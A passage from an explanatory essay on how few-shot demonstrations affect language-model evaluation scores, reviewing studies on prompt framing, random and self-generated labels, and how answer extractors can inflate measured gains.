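The number of demonstrations a model needs should depend on the probabilities it starts with, which come from its training. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after various kinds of further training. They found that a model with extra training on code might answer a question about who was president of the US and then continue with code, often with more answers embedded in it. Few-shot prompts reduced this problem, which the researchers attributed to weaker instruction-following. We would also expect this behavior if the extra training had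 made code files more probable to the model.

### LAMBADA, an early case

The best-known early example comes from GPT-3, a base model with 175 billion parameters. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested it on LAMBADA, a set of passages whose last word is missing and can be guessed only by reading the whole paragraph. The task is to predict the next word, which is what base models are trained to do. However, the missing word always ends its sentence, and nothing in the passage indicates this. The model therefore gives some probability to words that fit the passage but would continue the sentence, and these count as wrong answers. Earlier researchers had dealt with this by banning a list of such words.

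Brown and colleagues instead turned the passages into fill-in-the-blank exercises and put solved ones first. In their format, a demonstration looks like this:

```
Alice was friends with Bob. Alice went to visit her friend _____. → Bob
```

The LAMBADA benchmark tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage. In GPT-3's few-shot prompt, each example gives a passage with a blank just before the final full stop, then an arrow and the missing word. A few of these examples are enough to show that the answer is a single word that finishes the sentence. GPT-3 got 86.4% right with the examples and 76.2% without them, compared with 68.0% for the best earlier system.

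With only one demonstration, however, GPT-3 scored 72.5%. Brown and colleagues report that models of every size did worse with one demonstration in this format than with none, and suggest that the models need several examples to recognize the pattern. The few-shot format lowered the smallest model's accuracy by almost 20 points.

The zero-shot prompts did not use blanks and arrows, so the ten-point gain mixes the effect of the demonstrations with the effect of the new format. The one-shot and few-shot prompts shared a format, so the 13.9-point rise between them is better evidence for what the additional demonstrations did. The dip at one demonstration also fits the problem the theory identifies with unnatural prompts. In some GINC settings, accuracy fell at first and recovered as Xie and colleagues added examples. They attribute the initial fall to the distracting structure of the prompt.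 The calculation with three kinds of document can't produce a dip because it leaves out the negative effect of the joins.

GPT-3 may also have memorized some of LAMBADA. Brown and colleagues write that "a significant minority" of the test seems to have been in GPT-3's training data, but they found a negligible effect on its score. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021) attributes to them an estimate of 57% of the test examples, a majority, and suggests that the overlap did help GPT-3 in comparisons with other models. But memorization would raise all of GPT-3's scores on the test, so it wouldn't easily explain why the score fell with one demonstration and rose with more.

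GPT-3 gained much more from demonstrations on one set of factual questions than on another. Its score rose from 64.3% with no demonstrations to 71.2% with many on TriviaQA, and from 14.4% to 41.5% on WebQuestions. Brown and colleagues suggest that the questions in WebQuestions, or the style of their answers, were unlike what GPT-3 had seen in training. The demonstrations could show the model what an answer was supposed to look like, but they could hardly have supplied the missing facts for the rest of the test.

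### Finding the task without examples

Brown and colleagues left open whether GPT-3 learns a task from the prompt or recognizes one from its training. Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, argued that the model often recognizes the task, and called this task location. Their main example was translation from French. Ten pairs of sentences can't teach the vocabulary and grammar of French, so a model that translates well after reading them must already have been able to translate. If the examples only show the model which task is wanted, other text should be able to do the same.

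They tried two prompts with no examples in them. One had nothing but the names of the languages, each with a colon. The other set up a small scene:

```
A French phrase is provided: Le chat dort.
The masterful French translator flawlessly translates the phrase into English:
```

They ran both on two smaller GPT-3 models, Babbage and Curie, and scored the output with BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a reference translation. For comparison, they also ran prompts in the style of the GPT-3 paper.

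| Prompt | Examples | Babbage | Curie |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 paper style | 0 | 15.9 | 18.7 |
| GPT-3 paper style | 1 | 21.8 | 24.1 |
| GPT-3 paper style | 10 | 25.1 | 27.9 |
| Language names and colons | 0 | 23.5 | 33.3 |
| Language names and colons | 1 | 18.0 | 27.6 |
| Language names and colons | 10 | 24.1 | 33.4 |
| Masterful translator | 0 | 26.5 | 32.9 |

On Curie, both prompts without examples beat ten examples in the original style by at least five points, and adding ten examples to the prompt with colons raised its score by only 0.1. On Babbage, only the masterful translator prompt beat the ten examples. A single example made the results worse, as it had on LAMBADA. Reynolds and McDonell read the outputs and found that the model had treated the example as part of a continuing story.

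In many of the failures with the original zero-shot prompt, the model wrote another French sentence instead of a translation, or a row of underscores, as if for a student to fill in. Reynolds and McDonell expected that without these cases, the scores with no examples and with 64 would be close, but they didn't test this.

Reynolds and McDonell's evidence is narrow, since limited time and money kept them to one translation task. It also doesn't show that a good frame replaces examples entirely. OpenAI's scores with 64 examples, which they print alongside, were 36.4 and 38.3, well above anything in the table. That comparison may be unfair to their prompts, though. They matched Babbage and Curie with OpenAI's scores for models of 6.7 and 13 billion parameters, whereas Chen and colleagues list the two at 1.3 and 6.7 billion. If the lower figures are right, the 64-example scores came from larger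 models. The experiment does establish that the zero-shot scores in the GPT-3 paper were low partly because of the prompts. The argument from vocabulary applies to any task too large to fit into a few examples.

They advise writing a prompt that rules out unwanted continuations as well as allowing the wanted one. If a prompt contains an instruction to translate followed by a French sentence, the model may continue with more French. Quotation marks around the sentence make that less likely, and a label such as "English:" on the next line nearly rules it out. Even with newer base models, an instruction alone can fit several kinds of document. In an example from *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, the prompt asked for a creative solution to a student's problem, and Gemma-3-12B Base continued with "There will be partial credit for good ideas", as though the request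 came from an exam paper.

An evaluator could frame the plant question without examples by giving it a heading such as "Science quiz: the correct letter is printed after each question". In the calculation, this heading raises the starting probability of the quiz, and the evaluator can then add demonstrations to raise it further.

### Building a few-shot prompt

Every demonstration should have exactly the same layout as the final question, including the labels, spaces and number of line breaks. Any difference makes the model more likely to treat the final question as a different sort of text. The separator between demonstrations should be plain and not occur inside them. Brown and colleagues used one or two line breaks, depending on the task.

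The correct answers need to be balanced across the letters and in no obvious order. With four demonstrations, each letter can be correct once, in an order such as C, A, D, B. On GINC, rearranging the same four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points. The models were tiny and the text artificial, but this is still a good reason to run several orders and report the spread. *Benchmarking Large Language Model Capabilities for Conditional Generation* (2023) recommends drawing examples at random from the training set, because examples chosen by hand may suit one model and not another. An evaluator who does this can still redraw until the letters balance.

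More demonstrations usually help, but not always, so when a task had separate development questions, Brown and colleagues tried several numbers of demonstrations on those and used the best number for the test. Choosing the number on the test questions would inflate the score.

Prompt endings other than a trailing space can also cause problems. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) reports that base models often returned nothing when a programming prompt ended with the marks that close a block of code, probably because such marks often come at the end of a document. Removing the marks made the models write code.

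Generation needs a stopping rule because some models keep writing after they have answered, even without demonstrations. Chen and colleagues show one model that answered "Yes" to a question about cause and effect, then wrote two more questions of the same kind and answered them. For this reason, Harmon and colleagues set stop sequences when they gave base models demonstrations only to teach them the answer format. A stop sequence is a string that ends generation as soon as it appears.

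The separator between examples is the natural choice for marking where to cut off the model's output. *Benchmarking Large Language Model Capabilities for Conditional Generation* used double line breaks for both purposes. Cutting at a double line break fails if the model starts with a blank line or if an answer contains several paragraphs of reasoning. In those cases, it is safer to cut the output where a line starts with "Question:".

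A base model can lose points on code completion because it has no rule for when to stop. *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains* (2026) tested models on filling a gap in a program and counted an output as correct only if it matched the missing text exactly, so a base model that wrote the right line and then kept going scored zero. Cutting the outputs to length before scoring raised the scores of two base models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, by 6.3 and 6.0 points. After fine-tuning, the same cut added only 0.7 and 0.4 points, because the models had learned to stop. The models generated the same code with and without the cut, and these gains are an upper limit on what a stopping rule could add on that test.

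## What the examples convey

A demonstration contains several kinds of information. The earlier one about eggs has a layout, with the answer after the question. The question is a short one about school science, and the answer, "C", is one of four allowed letters, A to D. The answer is also correct, so a rule links the question to it. Changing "C" to "A", for dog, would break only that rule. Experimenters have used changes like this to find out which kind of information raises the score.

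### Changing one part of a demonstration

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) ran the best-known experiment of this sort in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*. They used 26 datasets, some for classification tasks such as judging sentiment and the rest for multiple-choice tests, and normally put 16 demonstrations in the prompt. They altered the demonstrations in different ways. The table uses one of their examples, a sentence from the financial news. Its correct label (the answer in a demonstration) is "neutral", and the other allowed labels are "positive" and "negative". The arrow stands for a line break.

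| What changes | Demonstration |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Panostaja did not disclose the purchase price. → neutral |
| The rule | Panostaja did not disclose the purchase price. → negative |
| The rule and the kind of input | Many accompanying marketing claims of cannabis products are often well-meaning. → negative |
| The rule and the allowed answers | Panostaja did not disclose the purchase price. → wave |
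| The layout, by removing the labels | Panostaja did not disclose the purchase price. |
| The layout, by removing the inputs | neutral |

To break the rule, they drew each label at random from the allowed ones, so some labels stayed correct by chance (about half in a task with two labels). To change the kind of input as well, they replaced the sentences with random ones from an unrelated collection of news text. To change the allowed answers, they replaced the labels with random English words.

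The experiments covered five base models, the largest of them GPT-3, and a sixth model, MetaICL, which had extra training on prompts full of demonstrations. They used two scoring methods for each model. The direct method is ordinary option scoring, while the channel method compares how probable the input is after each label.

Replacing correct labels with random ones lowered scores surprisingly little, by 0 to 5 percentage points. The average drop was 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice. Even when every label was wrong, models usually kept most of the gain from the demonstrations. GPT-J, a base model with 6 billion parameters, had the largest drop, nearly 10 points on classification, but still did significantly better than with no demonstrations.

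The other changes mattered more. Using unrelated sentences lowered scores by a further 3 to 16 points in three of the four setups. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered them by 5 to 16 points with the direct method, but by at most 2 with the channel method. Min and colleagues attribute this difference to what the model has to predict. The direct method has it predict the label, so seeing the allowed labels earlier in the prompt helps, whereas the channel method gives it the label and has it predict the input. Removing either the labels or the inputs altogether brought scores close to or below those without demonstrations.

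Min and colleagues conclude that the models had already learned the rule in pretraining, for example by associating favorable reviews with the word "positive". This agrees with Reynolds and McDonell's idea of task location, although Min and colleagues still consider demonstrations the clearest and easiest way to specify a task.

There are reasons to be careful with the averages. Random labels lowered GPT-J's score by nearly 14 points on the financial news dataset. On many classification datasets, three of the base models scored no better than guessing with the direct method, so wrong labels could hardly lower their accuracy. The multiple-choice prompts also had no lettered options. A demonstration paired the question "What creates a valley?" with a one-word answer, so a random label might be "feet" instead of "water". "Feet" still indicates that the answer should be a short noun, whereas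 a random label in the lettered format of the plant question indicates only that the answer is a letter.

### Three parts of the gain in free generation

Min and colleagues always chose among the allowed answers, even when the prompt contained no demonstrations, so boilerplate could not cost a model any points. Long, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Does In-Context Learning Really Learn?*, instead let models write and used an extractor to read the output. They tested four instruction-tuned models on nine classification datasets, with and without five demonstrations, and sorted every output into one of three groups:

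- An output is outside the label space if it gives none of the allowed answers, such as "neutral" when only "positive" and "negative" are allowed.
- It is in the label space but in the wrong format if it gives an allowed answer in a wording that the extractor doesn't recognize, such as "none-entailment" for "non-entailment".
- It is valid if the extractor finds an allowed answer, whether right or wrong.

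They then followed each question from the zero-shot prompt to the few-shot prompt and divided the change in accuracy into three parts. With N questions,

> label space = (right answers gained from outputs that were outside the label space − right answers lost to such outputs) / N
>
> format = (right answers gained from outputs in the wrong format − right answers lost to such outputs) / N
>
> discrimination = (valid answers that changed from wrong to right − valid answers that changed from right to wrong) / N

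Discrimination therefore covers only the questions with a valid answer both with and without demonstrations. Suppose a model answers 100 questions without demonstrations. It gives 70 valid answers, 50 of them right. Another 20 outputs are outside the label space, and 10 are in the wrong format. With demonstrations, all 100 answers are valid, and the model now gets 14 of those 20 questions and 8 of those 10 right. Among the 70 that were valid before, 9 wrong answers become right and 7 right answers become wrong. Accuracy rises from 50% to 74%, and of those 24 points, 14 come from label space, 8 from format and 2 from discrimination.

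The averages that Long and colleagues report look much like this invented case (all figures are in percentage points):

| Model | Label space | Format | Discrimination | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 8.8 | 5.3 | 0.9 | 19.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | 6.3 | 5.5 | 0.4 | 14.0 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 8.7 | 1.6 | −1.8 | 8.9 |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 10.8 | 2.8 | 0.1 | 17.0 |

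Mistral had the most dramatic result on TREC, a dataset of questions that models sort into six types. Going from zero to five demonstrations raised its share of valid outputs from 9.4% to 86.0% and its accuracy from 6.0% to 65.1%.

Discrimination was the unstable part. For ChatGPT it was +9.5 points on each of two paraphrase datasets and −16.6 on a hate-speech dataset, and every model had a negative value on at least three datasets. Among ChatGPT's outputs that were valid both with and without demonstrations, 13.1% changed from wrong to right and 10.4% changed from right to wrong. The demonstrations therefore changed many of the model's judgments, but introduced almost as many mistakes as they corrected.

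However, the reported figures for ChatGPT are inconsistent. By definition, the three parts should add up to the total gain of 19.3 points, but they add up to 14.9. The gap is largest on MRPC, a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing. ChatGPT already gave valid answers to 88.2% of the questions without demonstrations, and its accuracy rose by 36.3 points with them. Even if all the remaining outputs had become right answers, they would account for less than 12 points, so more than 24 points must have come from better judgments. Long and colleagues report 9.5. If their figures for label space and format are correct, ChatGPT's average for discrimination should be about 5 points instead of 0.9. That is still well below the 14 points from the other two parts, so the main conclusion holds, but discrimination was probably less marginal than they claim.

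They also replaced every correct label in the demonstrations with a wrong one. ChatGPT's share of newly valid outputs hardly changed (18.3% instead of 18.7%), and its average gain fell only from 19.3 to 18.1 points. Wrong labels show which labels are allowed just as well as correct ones do. But on TREC, ChatGPT's gain fell from 21.4 to 12.1 points, and Mistral's average gain fell by more than half.

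For three of the four models, an instruction that listed the allowed labels worked about as well as demonstrations. The instruction raised ChatGPT's average accuracy from 54.5% to 73.6%. Demonstrations raised it to 72.9%, and using both raised it to 73.4%. A base model might benefit less from the same instruction.

Another experiment by Long and colleagues shows that labels can matter a great deal. Instead of random demonstrations, they used the five training examples most similar to each question. This improved the average score of all four models, mainly through discrimination. Similar examples often share a label, and the models tended to give that label as their answer. In another test, the researchers allowed only similar examples whose labels were correct for those examples but wrong for the question. ChatGPT followed those labels, and its average gain of 22.0 points became a loss of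 17.5.

### Random labels with True and False

Shrivastava and colleagues provide more recent evidence, from January 2026, using base models. They investigated why internal coherence maximization worked. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) introduced this method to obtain labels from a base model without human help. The method starts with a few examples, typically eight, and labels them at random. It then adds and revises labels, looking for a set in which the model can predict each label from the others and no two labels contradict each other. Wen and colleagues found that the resulting labels were about as useful as correct ones on several tasks.

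Since the method starts from random labels, Shrivastava and colleagues tested how much random labels could achieve by themselves. They used the same four datasets, all of them in the form of a claim followed by "I think this Claim is", after which the model should predict "True" or "False":

- GSM8K here means checking proposed solutions to school mathematics problems, not solving the problems.
- TruthfulQA contains proposed answers to questions about which people have common misconceptions.
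- Alpaca contains pairs of responses to a request, and the claim is that one response is more helpful and harmless than the other.
- The gender dataset contains pairs of blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and the claim is that a particular one is by the man.

The model was Llama 3.1 8B for GSM8K and Llama 3.1 70B for the rest. Shrivastava and colleagues drew demonstrations from the training set and labeled half of them "True" and half "False" at random. They measured the benefit against the improvement from many demonstrations with correct labels:

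> share of the gap recovered = (random-label accuracy − zero-shot accuracy) / (many-shot correct-label accuracy − zero-shot accuracy)

With just two random-label demonstrations, the share was between 53% and 93% on GSM8K, TruthfulQA and Alpaca. The separate results vary quite a lot:

| Dataset | Random labels against zero-shot | Random labels against correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | about 10 points higher with four demonstrations | about 61% at best, against about 68% with 16 correct labels |
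| TruthfulQA | about 13 points higher with four demonstrations | lower |
| Alpaca | clearly higher with one demonstration | within 1 point |
| Gender | clearly lower | lower |

From these figures, zero-shot accuracy on GSM8K was about 51%. The test set has one right and one wrong solution for each problem, so this is hardly better than guessing. Random labels raised accuracy to about 61%, and only correct labels raised it further. On the gender dataset, the model already scored about 75% with no demonstrations, and many correct labels raised this only to about 78%. Random labels therefore had little room to help, and they lowered accuracy.

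The scoring method seems to rule out the simplest explanation for the gains, that the demonstrations made the output readable. Shrivastava and colleagues did not have the models write answers. They turned the next-token probabilities into a truth score and counted a claim as true if its score was above zero. That cut-off suggests that the score compares "True" directly with "False". If so, other tokens don't affect the result, and the demonstrations must have changed the balance between the two words. These prompts also no longer had the trailing space that may have affected the earlier study.

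Demonstrations could improve a model's accuracy by removing a bias. Suppose a model gives two true claims scores of 2.0 and 1.6, and two false claims scores of 0.9 and 0.5. If it counts any claim with a score above zero as true, it labels all four claims true and gets 50% right. If demonstrations with equal numbers of "True" and "False" lower every score by 1.2, the scores become 0.8, 0.4, −0.3 and −0.7, and the model gets 100% right. The true claims scored higher than the false ones even without the demonstrations, so the model could already tell them apart.

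Some indirect evidence supports this. In another experiment, Shrivastava and colleagues labeled training examples from zero-shot scores but made the labels logically consistent. If the highest-scoring solution to a mathematics problem scored above zero, they marked it and any others with the same numerical answer as true, and the rest as false. A general preference for "True" raises all the scores alike, so it doesn't change which solution ranks first. For GSM8K and Alpaca, fine-tuning the models on these labels worked almost as well as fine-tuning on correct ones. The zero-shot scores therefore contained a lot of information that a fixed cut-off at zero had hidden.

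Bias explains the result on Alpaca less well, since a single demonstration can't have equal numbers of each label. Shrivastava and colleagues suggest that examples make the task concept more salient to the model. After "I think this Claim is", a writer might comment on almost anything, such as how well a response is written, but a list of claims that each end in "True" or "False" makes a judgment of truth more likely. The inputs may help too, as they did in Min and colleagues' experiments. The reported results don't distinguish between these explanations.

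### Labels that a model makes for itself

Shrivastava and colleagues also replaced the random labels with the model's own predictions, a procedure they call bootstrapping. The model first labels a set of training examples zero-shot. Some of these examples, with their predicted labels, then become the demonstrations for labeling another set, and so on. In the main version, zero-shot predictions supplied the labels for prompts with eight demonstrations, and the predictions from those prompts supplied the labels for prompts with 128.

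On TruthfulQA, every round brought the score closer to that with correct labels. On GSM8K, the score took at least two rounds to improve much. On the gender dataset, where random labels had hurt performance, one round was enough to match the score with correct labels. Bootstrapping with enforced consistency recovered 83% to 100% of the gap on the three main datasets. The figure for TruthfulQA may be too high, because its consistency rule relied on knowing which answers had the same correct label.

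Random and bootstrapped demonstrations have the same layout, allowed answers and kind of input, but their labels differ in accuracy, so label accuracy evidently mattered on GSM8K and the gender dataset. The number of demonstrations also differed, but adding more randomly labeled ones did not raise the GSM8K result above about 61%. Shrivastava and colleagues expect self-generated labels to do significantly worse on less tidy datasets.

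The effect of mislabeled demonstrations depends on which labels are wrong as well as how many. Wen and colleagues randomly changed some correct labels until the set was exactly as accurate as the labels from their method, internal coherence maximization. The method's labels gave substantially better results in many-shot prompts. The researchers suspect this is because those labels agree better with the model's understanding of the task. For example, if a model wrongly treats a popular myth as true, labeling the myth "True" is consistent with its other judgments, but labeling an obvious fact "False" is not.

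### Evidence that labels matter

Other researchers challenged the results of Min and colleagues within months. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) reanalyzed such experiments and found that insensitivity to labels was "not consistent across all experimental settings". In a later version of their own paper, Min and colleagues acknowledged that paper's finding that systematically reversed labels substantially lower classification scores.

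Model size also matters. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) reversed a growing share of the labels in the demonstrations. In many model families, the large models started with higher accuracy and lost it as the share grew, while the small models did not. The base GPT-3 family was an exception on most tasks, probably because even its largest model had trouble beating chance. On two of the datasets, that model only matched chance, while the largest instruction-tuned GPT-3 model scored above 80%. If a model can't do a task with correct labels, reversing the labels reveals little about whether it uses them.

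*In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) avoids this problem by marking the cases in which a model given ordinary labels did no better than guessing. In the other cases, reversing the labels usually made performance significantly worse. Each difference is an average over 100 runs, using as many demonstrations as the model and task allowed.

These findings are compatible with random labels having only a small effect. Reversed labels follow a consistent rule, the opposite of the usual one, which a model can infer from the examples. When the labels are random, there is no rule to infer, so the model may rely on what it learned in pretraining.

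The earlier calculation with document types can illustrate this. Suppose a model initially assigns a 99% probability to the usual rule for a sentiment task and 1% to the reversed rule, and that under either rule, a label follows the rule 70% of the time. Each label that fits the usual rule multiplies the odds in its favor by 7/3, and each label that contradicts it multiplies them by 3/7.

| Demonstrations | Probability of the usual rule |
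|---|---|
| None | 99% |
| 16 random labels, 8 right and 8 wrong | 99% |
| 4 reversed labels | 77% |
| 8 reversed labels | 10% |
| 16 reversed labels | about 0.01% |

The numbers are invented, but they show how the same model could ignore 16 random labels and follow 16 reversed ones, and why labels can matter more when there are more of them. If an uneven draw made 11 of the 16 random labels wrong, the usual rule would fall to about 38%. This is a good reason to repeat a random-label test with several draws.

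In *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) named two abilities that may be involved. Task recognition means identifying a familiar task from the demonstrations, even if their labels are wrong, and applying what the model learned in pretraining. Task learning means picking up a new link between inputs and labels from the demonstrations. To test task learning, the researchers replaced meaningful labels with symbols, such as 0 and 1 for "negative" and "positive". A model can't have learned in pretraining which symbol stands for which sentiment, so it has to learn this from the examples.

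In tests of GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT models on many classification datasets, task recognition alone produced scores well above chance, but it did not improve with larger models or more demonstrations. Task learning appeared only as models grew, and improved steadily with more demonstrations. This would explain much of the disagreement. A small model with a few demonstrations depends on task recognition, for which random labels are good enough. A large model with many demonstrations can also do some task learning, so correct labels raise its scores and reversed ones lower them. The results on GSM8K fit this pattern, since random labels stopped helping after about four demonstrations, while correct ones helped up to 16.

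The balance may not depend on size alone. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, measured both abilities at different points in pretraining and found that they competed. Models did worse at in-context learning when the competition was stronger. Two models of the same size could therefore react differently to wrong labels because of differences in their training.

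Most of this evidence comes from experiments in 2022 and 2023 on models such as GPT-3, OPT and the first LLaMA, and the sizes at which their behavior changed may not apply to a base model from 2026. The newer experiments with Llama 3.1 confirm that random labels can produce much of the gain in a more recent base model. They also show the limits of that result more clearly, since random labels fell short of correct ones on mathematics and hurt performance on the gender dataset. Shrivastava and colleagues found another limit when they fine-tuned on about 30,000 examples instead of about 2,000. Correct labels then brought roughly 10 more points, while most of the self-labeling methods brought none, presumably because so many correct labels taught the models something new.

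If demonstrations with random labels raise a model's score well above chance, the model must have had some of the ability beforehand, because random labels carry no information about which answers are right. The gain doesn't show which other parts of the demonstrations caused it. It also doesn't show that labels never matter, because researchers usually run such tests on tasks whose rule a model could have learned in pretraining.

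Wen and colleagues built a task that makes the difference clear. They generated pairs of poems in which exactly one mentioned the sun, and defined that one as better. They told the model only to judge which poem was better. Internal coherence maximization did no better than guessing, as they had expected, because a language model has no basis for connecting a poem's quality with the sun. Random labels would not help either, because a model can learn the rule from examples only if their labels follow it.

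## How the scoring method can hide or create a gain

Demonstrations can raise a score without improving any of a model's judgments, because a score under free generation also depends on how often the extractor finds an answer. Suppose a model answers N questions, the extractor finds an allowed answer in V of the outputs, and C of those answers are correct. If the evaluator counts every other output as wrong, then

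> accuracy = C / N = (V / N) × (C / V)

A model's score is its valid-answer rate multiplied by its accuracy among valid answers. A model that gives a valid answer half the time and gets 80% of those right scores 40%. If demonstrations raise the valid-answer rate to 100% and accuracy among valid answers stays the same, the score doubles. An evaluator who drops the outputs without a valid answer reports only the accuracy among valid answers, which is 80% in both cases. Option scoring always returns one of the options, so its valid-answer rate is 100%.

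### A score that rose 26-fold

*Actions Speak Louder than Words* (Mukherjee, Bali and Sitaram, 2026) reports an extreme case from a study of how language models use tools in 41 languages. One of the models was OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, which is instruction-tuned, so the case shows how scoring works but is little evidence about base models. The prompt asked for steps in a fixed form, each naming a tool after the word "Action:", and the study used a single search pattern to find them. GPT-OSS often wrote a sentence such as "We will use Translate." instead. Four of the benchmarks had known answers, which gave 14,000 scored runs for each number of demonstrations.

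| Demonstrations | Valid-answer rate | Accuracy among valid answers | Accuracy | Possible accuracy if every output had a valid answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.1% | 81.3% | 1.7% | 2% to 100% |
| 2 | 58.4% | 75.7% | 44.2% | 44% to 86% |
| 4 | 61.2% | 74.2% | 45.4% | 45% to 84% |

With no demonstrations, the model gave valid answers 2.1% of the time, and 81.3% of those were correct, for an overall accuracy of 1.7%. With four demonstrations, it gave valid answers 61.2% of the time, and 74.2% of those were correct, for an overall accuracy of 45.4%. Overall accuracy rose because the valid-answer rate rose 29-fold, while accuracy among valid answers fell by about a tenth. Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that the demonstrations made the model "legible, not smarter".

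The last column shows how little the scores alone can establish. Suppose every output had contained a valid answer, and the answers that were already valid had stayed the same. In the worst case, all the additional answers are wrong and accuracy doesn't change. In the best case, they are all right, so

> (V / N) × (C / V) ≤ accuracy with all answers valid ≤ (V / N) × (C / V) + (1 − V / N)

With no demonstrations, the range runs from 0.017 to 0.017 + 0.979 = 0.996. With four, it runs from 0.454 to 0.454 + 0.388 = 0.842. The second range lies inside the first, so the demonstrations could have improved the model's answers, made them worse or left them unchanged.

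Comparing accuracy among valid answers alone, 81.3% against 74.2%, doesn't show whether the model's ability changed, because the first figure comes from a selected group of 299 outputs and the second from 8,567. Suppose a test has 50 easy questions, of which a model can get 90% right, and 50 hard ones, of which it can get 30% right. Without demonstrations, it gives valid answers to ten questions, all easy, and gets nine right. With demonstrations, it answers all 100 and gets 60 right. Accuracy among valid answers falls from 90% to 60%, although the model's ability hasn't changed. This comparison could also hide a real improvement. If the demonstrations had taught the model enough to get half the hard questions right, accuracy among valid answers would still have fallen, to 70%.

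Mukherjee and colleagues argue that if the demonstrations had been teaching the task, four would have worked better than two. This is weak evidence, since two may be enough to teach a short procedure. Their results for another model, Qwen3, also suggest that demonstrations can do more than fix the format. On three of the benchmarks, the search pattern could read Qwen3's steps in practically every run without demonstrations. Two demonstrations still raised its accuracy from 78.2% to 88.5% on reading comprehension, from 85.5% to 91.9% on cause and effect, and from 61.1% to 75.6% on inference. (Readable steps don't guarantee a readable final answer, so format may explain part of this.)

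Mukherjee and colleagues also write that the parser was broken, not the model. They estimate that a more tolerant parser could find a tool name in about three quarters of the failed runs. However, an output like "We will use Translate." doesn't answer the question, so no parser could have scored it as correct. In runs like this, the demonstrations must have made the model continue until it wrote an answer. Mukherjee and colleagues recommend reporting the failure rate next to every score and not ranking models that fail on more than about 20% of runs.

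### The same outputs, read by two extractors

Sometimes the model writes an answer but the extractor misses it. In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) measured how much of a reported gain from reinforcement learning can arise this way. The models were trained on problems whose answers a program can check, mostly in mathematics. After such training, developers often test a model on other subjects and take a higher score as a sign that its new skills transfer.

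In one example, the base model Qwen2.5-7B was asked for a runner's average speed and ended its output with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s." The trained model put the same letter inside `\boxed{}`, a typesetting command that draws a frame around an answer. An extractor that checks only the box counts the trained model's answer and misses the base model's. With this extractor, measured accuracy on 500 questions from ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, rose by 30.6 points after training.

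Lyu scored every output with two kinds of extractor. The harness extractors were copies of programs from public evaluation and training code. The fixed extractor, which Lyu wrote, accepts an answer in a box, after a phrase such as "the answer is", on a line by itself, or after "option" or "choice". It applies the same rules to both models and counts an output as wrong if it finds no answer. Then

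> reported gain = trained model's accuracy − base model's accuracy, with the harness extractor
>
> fixed gain = trained model's accuracy − base model's accuracy, with the fixed extractor
>
> format gain = reported gain − fixed gain

In the ARC-Challenge example, the fixed gain was 9.8 points, so the format gain was 20.8 points, or 68% of the reported gain.

The main result combines four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models on MMLU, MMLU-Pro and ARC-Challenge. The average gain was 22.5 points with the harness extractors but only 4.0 points with the fixed extractor on the same outputs, so format gain made up 82% of the total. Among outputs where the fixed extractor could find an answer, 66.9% of the trained models' outputs contained a box, compared with 29.5% of the base models', which mostly stated the answer in the text. Format gain still made up 79% of the total when the prompt asked for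 a box.

Lyu wrote the fixed extractor, so its rules could have produced the result. As a check, two language models read 2,720 of the responses without being told which model had written them, and a third settled disagreements. Based on their readings, format accounted for 77% of the gain, compared with 82% using the extractor. Under a rule Lyu had set in advance, this comparison was inconclusive because the sample was too small to tell whether the two figures differ. By either figure, format accounted for most of the gain, although no person checked the readings.

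The measured gain depended heavily on the choice of harness extractor. On the same ARC-Challenge outputs, one public extractor gave a gain of 30.6 points, while another that also takes letters from the text gave a gain of 1.0. A third, which looks for a line beginning "Answer:", gave a loss of 1.8. Even the fixed extractor missed some of the base model's answers here. On a sample of 80 questions, the independent readers found that both models got 90% right.

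A low share of format gain doesn't show that a model's judgments improved. Format gain covers only answers that a model states where the harness extractor doesn't look, so it leaves out the gain from stating an answer where the model previously gave none. In a pilot experiment on MMLU, the fixed extractor found an answer in 54.8% of the base model's outputs, and 55.8% of those answers were right. For the trained model, it found an answer in 75.8% of outputs, and 56.7% were right. Accuracy, which is the product of these two rates, rose from 30.6% to 43.0%, almost entirely because the trained model gave an answer more often. All of that rise counts as genuine gain under the fixed extractor, and the share of format gain was only 31%.

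The 82% may not apply to larger models either. Lyu also tested a 32-billion-parameter pair trained with a different method, and only 2.1% of its reported gain was format gain. That base model already put nearly every answer in a box when the prompt asked for one. The trained model rarely used a box unless asked. The difference could come from the model's size, the training method or the base model, and one pair isn't enough to tell which.

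The 82% figure is also not an estimate for any published gain, because Lyu generated new outputs with new prompts, and nearly all of the gain came from extractors that check the box first. The developers of the four trained models used an evaluation script that also reads letters in the text, so their results probably contain less gain from format.

Lyu changed only the extractor and kept the outputs the same, so the model, the prompt and the generation settings can't explain the difference in scores. This method requires the stored outputs, which Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, who compared published scores, had asked researchers to release.

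Lyu studied training, but demonstrations could produce the same kind of gain. If every demonstration ends with a boxed answer, a base model is likely to box its own answer too. When the scoring method extracts only boxed answers, the score will then rise even if the answers are the same.

### When the model doesn't have to write

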